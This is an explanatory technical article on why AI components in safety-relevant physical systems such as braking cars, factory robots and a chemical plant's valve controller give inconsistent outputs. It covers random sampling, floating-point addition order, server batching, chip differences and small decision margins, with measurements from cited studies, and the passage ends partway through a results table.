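# Inconsistent AI outputs in safety-relevant physical systems

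## What counts as an inconsistent output?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software senses the physical world and acts on it, such as a car with automatic braking, a warehouse robot, an aircraft or a chemical plant. Many of these systems now include an AI component, a trained model that carries out one of the system's functions while the system runs. An AI component gives an inconsistent output when its output changes although nothing relevant to the task has changed. For example, a camera model may label a pedestrian as a person in one frame and fail to detect them in the next. Such changes can lead to a collision or a spill, and they also make the system harder to test.

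### Sensing, deciding and acting

Engineers usually describe these systems as a cycle. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automated emergency braking as an example. In the sensing stage, software turns raw signals into a model of the surroundings that gives the position, outline and motion of each nearby car or cyclist. The planning stage uses that model to work out whether there is a risk of collision and what to do about it, and the acting stage applies the brakes. The cycle then repeats as a closed loop, meaning that the system's actions, in this case braking, change what it senses next.

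A trained model can take over one stage of the cycle or nearly all of it. A car's object detector handles only the sensing, and conventional software can do the rest. The detector takes an image, outputs boxes that each have a label and a confidence score, and discards the boxes that score below a threshold.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text and outputs robot movements, often with written reasoning. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model controlling a pair of robot arms at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. One arm picked a transparent bag of accessories from a cluttered pile and put it into a cardboard box, and the other pressed the bag flat. The model output action chunks, which are short sequences of future movements issued at once, and computed new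 ones while the arms were still moving. The model's success rate fell short of the team's expectations. Fortune (2026) reported that the robotics company Nomagic already runs another such model in customers' warehouses, where Nomagic says it has roughly halved the rate at which stuck robots call for human help.

The third example is a model that sets two valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust those valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2023), the engineering company that supplied the model, announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, reports that the model first learned on a simulator built from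 plant data. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. Engineers then let the model set the valves directly, and it has now run for more than four years. Rule-based limits still form a safety envelope, which the system may not cross whatever the model outputs. Operators can also switch back to the conventional controller as a fallback, meaning a simpler controller, human takeover or safe stop that replaces the model when it can't be trusted.

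The advisory months at ENEOS resemble the other large use of AI in engineering, helping people design parts or plan maintenance, because a person can check the output before anything physical depends on it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives this as a reason why AI for design and maintenance planning may be easier to justify than AI in plant operation. In a moving car, a person has no time to check a detector's output before the car acts on it.

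### Five kinds of inconsistency

In this definition, a change is relevant if it changes what the right output would be. For an emergency brake, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb is relevant, but a little extra noise in the camera image is not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of software agents, defines consistency more narrowly. It uses the term only for repeated runs under identical conditions and counts steadiness under altered conditions as robustness. That distinction is hard to apply to a moving machine, because a camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice, so the wider definition is more useful here.

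Nondeterminism is the narrowest case, where the same model gives different outputs for exactly the same input. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo can behave this way by design. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the model takes camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes out a reason for its driving decision. It then turns random noise, step by step, into the acceleration and curvature values that define the car's path, so fresh noise can produce a different path. Adelard's report states that AI components, like any software, give the same output for the same input. That is a fair description of a model with no random step, though rounding in computer arithmetic can make even that model's outputs vary. It does not fit a model that starts from new noise each time.

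The simplest measure is the share of repeated runs that agree. If engineers feed one recorded scene to a braking model ten times, and eight runs output "brake" while two do not, agreement is 80%. Rabanser and colleagues use a stricter score for tasks that a system either completes or fails. They take the success rate p over repeated runs of one task, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over tasks. A task that succeeds in eight runs of ten scores 0.36, one that succeeds in five scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1. Engineers need a tolerance to compare paths, because two paths rarely match exactly and both may be safe. An overall success rate does not measure consistency. Zhu and colleagues tested their robot on randomly placed bags and removed each bag after one attempt, so their results show how often the robot failed but not whether it would have failed twice on the same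 pile.

Outputs can also change between nearly identical inputs. In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022) ran Mask R-CNN, a leading object detector of the time, on two street images taken 0.03 seconds apart. Both images showed the same four people, and the detector found three in each, but it missed a woman in the first and a man in the second. They measure consistency as the share of objects present in both images that the detector either found in both or missed in both. The street images score (4 − 2)/4 = 50%, although the detector was 75% accurate on each. The detectors they tested averaged between 83.2% and 97.1% across neighbouring frames of whole videos.

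An output can be inconsistent over time by flickering, or switching back and forth while the thing observed stays the same. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on video detection, describes the usual cause. The detector scores each frame separately, so when blur, a change of light or a partly hidden body pushes the score below the threshold for one frame, it misses a person who is still in view. Unstable classification of this kind preceded the fatal crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

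A natural measure of flicker is the number of label changes per second while the true object is unchanged. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026), a study of surgical video, uses a close relative: it divides the image into 28 sectors and counts label changes per sector per minute. Suppose a camera takes ten frames, at ten frames per second, of one pedestrian standing at a kerb, and the detector outputs:

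| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The output changes four times, after frames 2, 3, 6 and 8. Ten frames span nine intervals of 0.1 seconds, so the rate is 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4 changes per second. A detector that outputs "yes" seven times and then "no" three times is also right in seven frames of ten, but its rate is only 1.1. It is arguably more dangerous, because it has missed the pedestrian for three frames in a row, and a car at 50 km/h covers about four metres in 0.3 seconds. *Albireo* keeps tracking a confirmed object through at most two missed detections in a row, which could bridge both gaps in the table but not the three-frame gap. A report that gives a flicker rate should therefore also give the length of the longest gap.

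Differences also arise between copies or versions of a model. Two cars with identical software may interpret a scene differently because their cameras sit at slightly different angles, and an updated model may give different outputs from the one it replaces. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) notes that an update can improve overall performance and still flip individual predictions unpredictably. Researchers call the number of flipped predictions "churn", and the same count can measure disagreement between two copies. Some churn is welcome, since a flip may correct an old error. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) also treats a flip from one wrong answer to another as benign. That is reasonable for a classification score but less so for a car, which may brake for a pedestrian mislabelled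 as a cyclist and not for one mislabelled as a plastic bag.

The flips that matter most for safety turn a right answer into a wrong one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, gives the standard measure, the negative flip rate, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong. If the old version handles 90 of 100 test scenes correctly, and the new one fails 4 of those but correctly handles 7 that the old one failed, the total rises to 93 and the negative flip rate is 4/90, or 4.4%.

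The last kind of inconsistency is between two outputs of one system. Some driving models write a reason and then output a path, and the two can conflict. This stretches the definition a little, because nothing has to change over time. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, collected scenes in which a model's written reason committed it to moving left or right, and checked on which side the path ended. AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155, roughly what a coin toss would give. The test itself may cause some of the mismatch, since a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right can still end on the right. But the typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart, against 7.06 metres for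 AutoVLA, so Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction carried almost no information about its movement.

### Consistency and correctness

None of these measures shows whether an output is right. Tung and colleagues point out that a detector that finds nothing in any image is 0% accurate and 100% consistent, and a robot that fails a task on every attempt gets a perfect 1 under the formula of Rabanser and colleagues. The two properties vary separately:

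| | Mostly correct | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | A braking system stops for a test dummy in nearly every trial | A braking system never slows for a dummy in one type of clothing |
| **Unsteady** | A detector finds a pedestrian in most frames but drops the person now and then | A detector finds one of two people in each frame, and a different one each time |

Both cells in the upper row come from real tests. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American testing body, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one trial. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, whether or not researchers lit the crossing. Their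 repeated failure to slow is a clear case of steady error, though the fault may not lie in a trained model, because the IIHS tested complete braking systems and could not tell why these two performed poorly.

Tung and colleagues see an advantage in consistent errors. If a collision-prevention system always misses the same 5% of objects, engineers can look for what those objects have in common, such as reflective strips. Misses that vary are much harder to trace. A consistent error is therefore easier to fix, but until engineers fix this one, the system will miss a road worker in reflective clothing every time.

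An output that changes because the scene has changed is not inconsistent. When a traffic light turns red, its label should change too. Moving cameras make inconsistency easy to overcount, because a pixel's label can change when the pixel shows a different part of the scene. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures flicker in drone video as the share of pixels whose label changes from one sampled frame to the next. For one model, this share averaged 30.25% across five scenes. Correcting for the drone's movement lowered it to 26.24%, so about four percentage points of the measured flicker came from that movement.

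The surgical study faced a similar difficulty, since the tissue in view changes as the instrument moves inward. The researchers applied the same count to clinicians' labels to estimate how much change to expect. They also measured whether the model recognised the peritoneum, the membrane that lines the abdominal cavity, within two seconds of when the clinicians marked it. This second test was needed because a model that repeated one label throughout would have a perfect flicker score.

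### Functional safety and the safety case

Functional safety, a discipline that predates these models, aims to show that protective functions work, and fail, in a controlled way. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how engineers identify the harms a system could cause, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and change the design until the risk falls below a level that society tolerates. Technical standards define four safety integrity levels, which set how much rigour engineers must apply. Traffic lights might need level 1, and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft level 4. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

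Rueß and Burton express the central claim of a safety argument for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of states in which the car is known to be safe and EB is the braking function. Engineers must show that braking from any state in S leads to a state in S. They have traditionally supported claims like this largely by testing, which Rueß and Burton argue depends on deterministic behaviour. A deterministic function that passes a test on a recorded scene will pass it again, but a nondeterministic component may not, because each run is one draw from a range of possible results.

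One proposed remedy is a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes. It examines each action the AI component proposes, and a switch hands control to a conventional channel if the action looks unsafe. Adding more AI channels helps less than it might seem to, because one cause can make several supposedly independent channels fail together (common-cause failure). Adelard warns that spreading a task over many identical AI systems may therefore bring little benefit. Training each copy on the data in a different order adds some variety, but it affects behaviour unpredictably and doesn't correct errors in the shared training data.

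## Why can a model give a different output when nothing has changed?

A trained model is a fixed list of numbers, called weights. To produce an output, a computer multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. In theory, the same input always gives the same output, but in practice the output can vary because engineers have built in a random step, the computer adds the numbers in a different order, the hardware fails, or the sensor data arrives at a different moment.

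### Random sampling

The simplest cause is random sampling. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies, notes that engineers usually build in this randomness on purpose. Suppose a driving model that writes out its reasons gives "slow down" a probability of 70% and "continue" 30%. Over many runs on the same recorded scene, it will write "continue" about three times in ten.

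Engineers can remove this randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding or "temperature zero". They can also make runs repeatable by starting the random number generator from the same number, the seed, each time. A fixed seed also works for models that turn random noise into a path, such as Alpamayo, but the choice of seed is arbitrary, and another seed might have produced a different path. Object detectors and small controllers usually have no random step after training.

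### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most model weights in floating point, a format like scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by an American AI company, shows why the order of addition then matters, using the sum 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰:

- **Addition first.** The exact value of 0.1 + 10²⁰ has 22 digits, and the usual 64-bit format keeps about 16. The computer drops the 0.1 and stores 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0.
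- **Subtraction first.** 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ is exactly 0, and adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Real models rarely mix numbers of such different sizes, but they add up thousands of products in each layer, and nearly every addition introduces a small rounding error. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct total, zero.

A computer that always adds numbers in the same order always makes the same rounding errors, so rounding can cause nondeterminism only if something changes the order. Parallel processing may change it. A graphics processor (GPU) spreads a calculation over many cores, and if each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first.

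Some vision systems can give different outputs because they add the same values in an order that can vary between runs. *Detectable by Design* (2026) describes a model that does this in an early step as it picks out distinctive points on 3D objects. The model's internal scores differed by less than 0.0003 between two runs with the same seed. The system then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the strongest of several neighbouring candidates and discards the rest. The small differences occasionally changed which candidate the system kept, affecting 0.1% of the chosen points on average and at most 2% for any one object.

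Many people had blamed the same effect for inconsistent outputs from language models, but Thinking Machines Lab found that it plays no part in them. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit each time. Software for running language models can usually give each core a complete sum, or combine partial sums in a fixed order, so it doesn't matter which core finishes first.

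### From a rounding difference to a different word

A made-up example shows how a rounding difference can change the output. Suppose a driving model is choosing between the words "brake" and "continue" on a chip that keeps three significant digits, slightly more than bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. The score for "brake" is the sum of one contribution of 12.3 and five of 0.04 each, so its exact value is 12.5. The score for "continue" is 12.4.

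1. In the first run, the chip adds the small contributions to 12.3 one at a time. Each addition gives 12.34, which rounds back to 12.3, so "brake" ends on 12.3.
2. In the second run, the chip splits the sum between two cores. One core adds the five small contributions and gets 0.2, and the chip then adds this to 12.3, so "brake" ends on 12.5.
3. The model takes the higher score, which is "continue" in the first run and "brake" in the second.
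4. The chosen word becomes part of the input for the next word, so the rest of the text can differ too, and so can a path that depends on it.

The third step needs the top two scores to be nearly tied, and measurements on real models support this. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same language models in two 16-bit formats, always taking the top-scoring token. Changing the format typically shifted a score by about 0.026. In one test, a small model gave different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 maths problems. The median gap between its top two scores was about 0.00001 at the point where the texts first differed, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two scores were exactly tied. For the problems where the texts matched, the median gap was 5.9.

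The differences then build up as the text gets longer. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three language models in bfloat16 and changed only the number of inputs the GPU handled together. The first generated token changed for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token the two runs differed for 25% of inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps far more digits, no token changed at any position Khatri checked.

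A small difference between runs can change a detector's label when a confidence score lies almost exactly on the threshold, for example if one run gives 0.500001 and another 0.499999. The difference can't spread from word to word, because a detector doesn't generate text.

### Requests that share a server

Companies usually run large language models on servers that process many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with demand. Kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication, split their sums differently for different batch sizes, because a split that keeps every core busy on a large batch may leave some idle on a small one. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

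Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

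Both birthplaces are correct, so this experiment shows variation without error. But in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, have a further source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that limits on each expert's capacity can make a token's route depend on the other requests in the batch.

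A robot that sends its camera images to a shared server can get different outputs for the same image because the server's batch size varies. Running the model on board, one input at a time, largely avoids this problem because the batch size never changes.

### Different chips and software

A company may run one model on several kinds of chip, or move it to a new kind when a supplier changes, and the chips can legitimately give different results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging models, doesn't specify the order of all operations, so the order depends on each chip's software.

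The most relevant measurements for vehicles come from *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026), a Korea Automotive Technology Institute study that ran an image classifier on small computers and accelerators of the kind found in robots and cars. In 32-bit floating point, every pair of devices agreed on the label for all 1,000 test images. Engineers often convert such models to 8-bit integers to save time and memory. After this conversion, two devices still agreed on all 1,000 images if they used the same integer kernel, but on only 958 to 965 if they used different ones. Even the processor and GPU inside one NVIDIA Jetson board, a computer made for robots and vehicles, disagreed on 39 images. Their accuracy was almost the same (75.0% and 76.2%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the disagreement.

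This is surprising, since integers add up exactly in any order. Shin attributes the differences to the next step, in which the chip scales each total back down to 8 bits and rounds it, and different kernels round differently. However, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, found identical outputs on two Raspberry Pi boards whose processors use different instructions. They tested two standard 8-bit image classifiers on 500 images each. They expect differences on some Intel-type processors, where one instruction caps intermediate totals at 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 exceeds the cap, and whether the chip clips it depends on how the chip groups the products.

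The two results are hard to reconcile fully. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also got identical 8-bit outputs across chips with ONNX Runtime, the software in which Shin found differences, but they used a much smaller network. The safest reading is that 8-bit arithmetic can be reproducible across chips, but only if the kernels also round alike. Engineers have to check this for each pair of devices. Shin tested one unit of each device, so the results are better evidence about those kernels than about whole product lines.

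*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that different cards of the same GPU model produced identical outputs, but that major updates to the kernel library shifted the model's internal values by 1–5%, even though the model itself had not changed.

The code around a model can also cause differences. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) traced disagreements between a CPU and a GPU to their listing a detector's candidate boxes in different orders before non-maximum suppression. Sorting the boxes by score and then by position restored agreement. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) tested one classifier on the same stored photos on five phones. Two gave slightly different results from the other three, but all five agreed on images in PNG format, which suggests that the phones differed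 in how they decoded compressed photos.

### Hardware faults and late data

A charged particle or a failing circuit can flip a single bit, turning a 0 into a 1. The effect depends on which bit flips. If the last bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 flips, the weight changes by about 0.00000006, which will almost never matter. If the highest bit of its exponent flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the output is probably meaningless. A flip in a stored weight lasts until the software reloads the model, though error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips in storage. A flip during a calculation may affect only one frame, and it is harder to investigate because running the same input again will almost certainly give the normal answer.

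Timing can change the output even when every calculation is exact. Suppose a car's software reads the newest camera image every 100 milliseconds, and the camera takes 30 images a second. In one run, an image arrives just before the software reads it. In another, the same image arrives a few milliseconds late or not at all, and the software uses the previous one. At 50 km/h the car moves about half a metre between two images, so a pedestrian ahead appears about half a metre further away in the older image. The model's output may therefore differ even though the driving situation is the same. This is not strictly nondeterminism in the model, because its input has changed.

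The model's own run time also varies. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that run times varied for driving models on several computers. One object detector had steadier timing on a desktop GPU than on the embedded boards. Run times can differ much more between devices. In Shin's tests, the same 8-bit classifier took 79 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 1,123 on an older type of processor. While the model runs, a robot may keep carrying out earlier commands, and *VLA-HWBench* (2026) notes that objects can move, so the model's observation is out of date before the robot acts on it.

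### Small networks and large server models

These causes matter to different degrees for a small network on its own chip, such as a detector in a camera, and for a large language model on a shared server:

| Cause | Small fixed network on a dedicated chip | Large model on a shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Usually absent | Normal unless engineers switch it off |
| Cores finishing in varying order | Absent on many chips, present in some vision operations | Rare |
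| Changing batch size | Absent if the chip handles one input at a time | The main cause once sampling is off |
| Different chips or software | Matters across a mixed fleet or after an update | Matters if the provider mixes GPU types or number formats |
| Bit flips | Possible | Possible |
| Late or missing data | Remains even if the arithmetic is exact | Remains, with network delay on top |

Tests on dedicated chips support the left-hand column. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that the AI accelerator in Apple's M1 chip gave identical results over 200 repeats, after recompiling the program, and at batch sizes from 1 to 128, because the compiled program fixes the order of addition. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes a small network that recognises human movement and gives matching predictions on two very different microcontrollers. According to CISA, plants typically keep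 the two kinds of model apart, using small predictive models close to the machinery and language models in business systems. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

The separation is weaker in robots and cars that run vision-language-action models. These models are large, run on an embedded computer, and often use a 16-bit format and a random step. Machines that process one input at a time avoid the batching problem, but they can still have most of the others.

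### The cost of repeatable computation

Adding in a fixed order usually takes longer, because the fastest order depends on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with an improved kernel took 42, about 1.6 times as long as the standard software. The lab had not put much effort into speed.

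The widely used language model servers vLLM and SGLang now include deterministic modes. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as standard serving, while their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance which ones run, so the batch no longer affects the choice. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, and its throughput was 15–324% higher than that of serving with batch-invariant kernels. On large servers, the slowdown from deterministic serving has fallen considerably in little more than a year.

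Another approach is to recalculate only near-ties. Du and colleagues redid the last step in 32-bit arithmetic when the top two scores were within 0.001 of each other. This added less than 4% to the running time and raised the share of identical texts across the two number formats by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more. Running the whole model in 32-bit is simpler but doubles the memory needed for the weights. Khatri had to move two of the three models to a larger GPU to do it, which may not be possible with a robot's onboard computer.

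Repeatable computation can be faster for small networks. In tests by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, converting one classifier to 8-bit integers cut its time per image from 149 to 30 milliseconds, and the outputs were identical on both boards. However, the 8-bit version labeled 34 of 500 images differently from the 32-bit original, so engineers who convert a model this way need to test it again.

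Slower computation also makes a moving machine less safe. If a deterministic mode lengthens a calculation from 100 to 160 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels another 0.8 metres before it can act on the image. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on why engineers need repeatability. If they need it to replay an incident exactly, for example, they may be able to use the slower mode only for the replay, provided the fast mode isn't what they are investigating.

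### What repeatable computation leaves open

Bit-identical computation guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, so a slightly different input can still change the output. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) started from a point where a language model's top two next words were almost tied, then changed the numbers representing the input by no more than about 0.00000001. Neighbouring points on their test grid gave different words about 16% of the time. They chose this point because it was a near-tie, and at ordinary points most changes of this size had no effect.

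A deterministic model can still detect a person in one camera frame and miss them in the next. Even on a deterministic chip, the detector that Tung and colleagues tested could miss a different person in each of their two street images, and it would repeat both mistakes every time an engineer replayed the images.

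## Why do small changes in the scene or a software update flip the output?

A classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. When the input changes slightly, the scores usually change slightly, but the label switches as soon as another score becomes the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores are equal. A small change in the scene can flip the output if the input lies close to this boundary or if the scores change steeply around that input. A software update can flip the output even for an identical input by moving the boundary.

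### Distance from the boundary

The distance between two scores is called a margin. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the correct label's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the model is wrong. To tell whether an output will change, engineers only need the gap between the top two scores, whichever label is correct.

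If the top label leads the runner-up by g, and its lead over any rival can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, then after a change of size d the lead is still at least g − L × d. This is above zero whenever d is less than g/L, so a change that small cannot flip the label. For example, if "pedestrian" scores 0.6 and the runner-up, "cyclist", scores 0.4, then g = 0.2. If L = 10, no change smaller than 0.2/10 = 0.02 can flip the label.

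The meaning of 0.02 depends on how engineers measure the input. If they store each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 1 and define d as the largest change in any pixel, 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Sensor noise of two or three levels then can't flip the label. But if a slight camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a dark coat may change by 0.5 or more. The guarantee doesn't cover that shift, although a person would hardly notice it. Under this rule, a change larger than g/L may or may not flip the label.

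L is hard to find. A simple method is to work out the most that each layer of the network can amplify a change and multiply the results. The product is never too low, but it can be far too high, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most. Suppose two numbers pass through two layers. The first layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a change, so the method gives 2 × 2 = 4, but the two layers together leave both numbers unchanged, so the true value is 1. For ten such pairs of layers, the method gives about a million. With g = 0.2, the method would guarantee the label only against changes smaller than about 0.0000002, when the true limit is 0.2.

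Calculating L exactly is usually impractical. Many networks contain units that switch on or off depending on the input, and the steepness of the scores depends on which units are on. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one, and large networks have millions of units. Engineers can instead measure how fast the scores change on sample images, but another image may have a steeper change, so this method can underestimate L.

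### How small margins produce flicker

The same rule applies to an object detector, except that the margin is the distance from the score to the confidence threshold instead of to a rival score. Successive video frames always differ a little. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) also expect small differences between training and use in cyber-physical systems because of signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration.

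Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.50, and its frame-by-frame scores for a distant pedestrian follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The score then falls below the threshold in about one frame in four. If each frame varies independently, a detector running at ten frames per second will change its output nearly four times a second. When the pedestrian comes closer and the average score rises to 0.80, the same variation will almost never cause a miss. In real video, neighbouring frames share the same blur or shadow, so misses tend to come in runs, and the output changes less often but has longer gaps in detection.

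Labels can flicker in the same way. In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), a classifier labelled one deer as a horse, a roe deer, a fallow deer and a red deer within a short series of consecutive frames. Several similar species probably had nearly equal scores, so small changes could reorder them.

A detector also outputs numbers, such as the position and size of a box, that can jitter even though they have no boundary to cross. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a stability score made up of confidence, position, size and heading. They argued that the standard accuracy scores for detection and tracking can't measure this stability.

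### Shifts of a single pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested the once widely held assumption that image networks are insensitive to small shifts. Most of these networks were convolutional, meaning they slide the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that responds to a wheel should respond to it anywhere. Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They made pairs of images that differed by a one-pixel shift or a one-pixel change in size, and counted how often the top label changed.

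When Azulay and Weiss cropped photographs the way developers usually do in training, a one-pixel shift changed the label for about 5% to 14% of images. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed the label for 11% to 29%. The crops are the better guide to ordinary use, because the networks had not trained on small pictures surrounded by black. Azulay and Weiss made the same kind of change to every image, without searching for the most harmful one as an attacker could.

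They traced the problem to subsampling, in which a network keeps only some positions, such as every second one, to reduce computation. Suppose a filter responds with 1 at position 4 and 0 everywhere else, and the network keeps only even positions. The kept responses add up to 1. If the object moves one pixel, the response moves to position 5, which the network discards, and the total falls to 0.

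A smoother response avoids this. If the filter responds with 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at positions 3, 4 and 5, the network keeps only the 1 at position 4. After a shift of one pixel, it keeps the 0.5 at position 4 and the 0.5 at position 6, and the total is still 1. This is an instance of the sampling theorem: a signal can be sampled without loss only if the samples are close enough together for its finest detail. Many networks break this condition in several layers. One of the tested networks keeps only every 60th position in each direction by its last layers, so its output is certain to stay the same for only 1 in 3,600 shifts.

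Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly shifted images taught networks to ignore shifts only for images much like those in the training set. Smoothing the responses before subsampling helped only partly. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) identifies another cause in the older designs, the final layers that give each position in the image its own weights. These layers can respond differently when an object moves, even if every earlier layer handles the shift correctly.

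### Nearly identical video frames

Video provides a more natural test than a one-pixel shift. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and compared it with up to ten frames before and ten after, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four trained reviewers discarded about a fifth of the pairs because the object, the background or the blur had changed noticeably. This left 57,897 images in sets that they judged to look alike.

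The researchers then counted a classifier as correct on a set only if it was correct on every frame. Across 45 classifiers, median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one group of videos and by 10 on the other. Three object detectors also lost 12 to 16 points of mean average precision, a standard score out of 100 for how well a detector finds objects, labels them and places their boxes.

This measure is strict because one wrong frame out of about 20 counts as a failure, but one wrong frame is also enough to make an output flicker. After training on video, ResNet-50 labelled 80.8% of the original frames correctly but only 65.7% of the worst frames. The gap of 15.1 percentage points means that the network mislabelled a lookalike of at least 18.7%, or nearly one in five, of the original frames it got right.

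The errors also clustered in certain videos. If the network had erred independently on each frame, it would have been right on all 20 or so frames in only about 1% of sets. In most videos the network was therefore either right throughout or wrong for long stretches, and a minority of videos produced the flicker. This fits the idea that flicker affects objects with small margins.

Improving this network's accuracy did not reliably make its outputs steadier. Training on video frames raised its ordinary accuracy by 13 points on the first group of videos, but the drop on the worst frame barely changed, from 15.0 to 15.1 points. On the second group, the drop shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points.

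### Measurements on more recent models

Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Under Scrutiny*, found a similar pattern in models that map lane lines, road edges and crossings from a car's sensors. They tested 42 models and variants, mostly designs from 2023 and 2024. To measure flicker, they compared the same map element in two frames a short time apart. A pair scored 1 if the model's confidence was on the same side of the threshold in both frames, and 0.5 if it was not. An average of 91.2 out of 100 means that 17.6% of pairs flickered, because each flicker lowers a pair's score from 1 to 0.5.

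| Model (camera only) | Accuracy (mean average precision) | Flicker score | Share of pairs that flickered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 44.1 | 91.2 | 17.6% |
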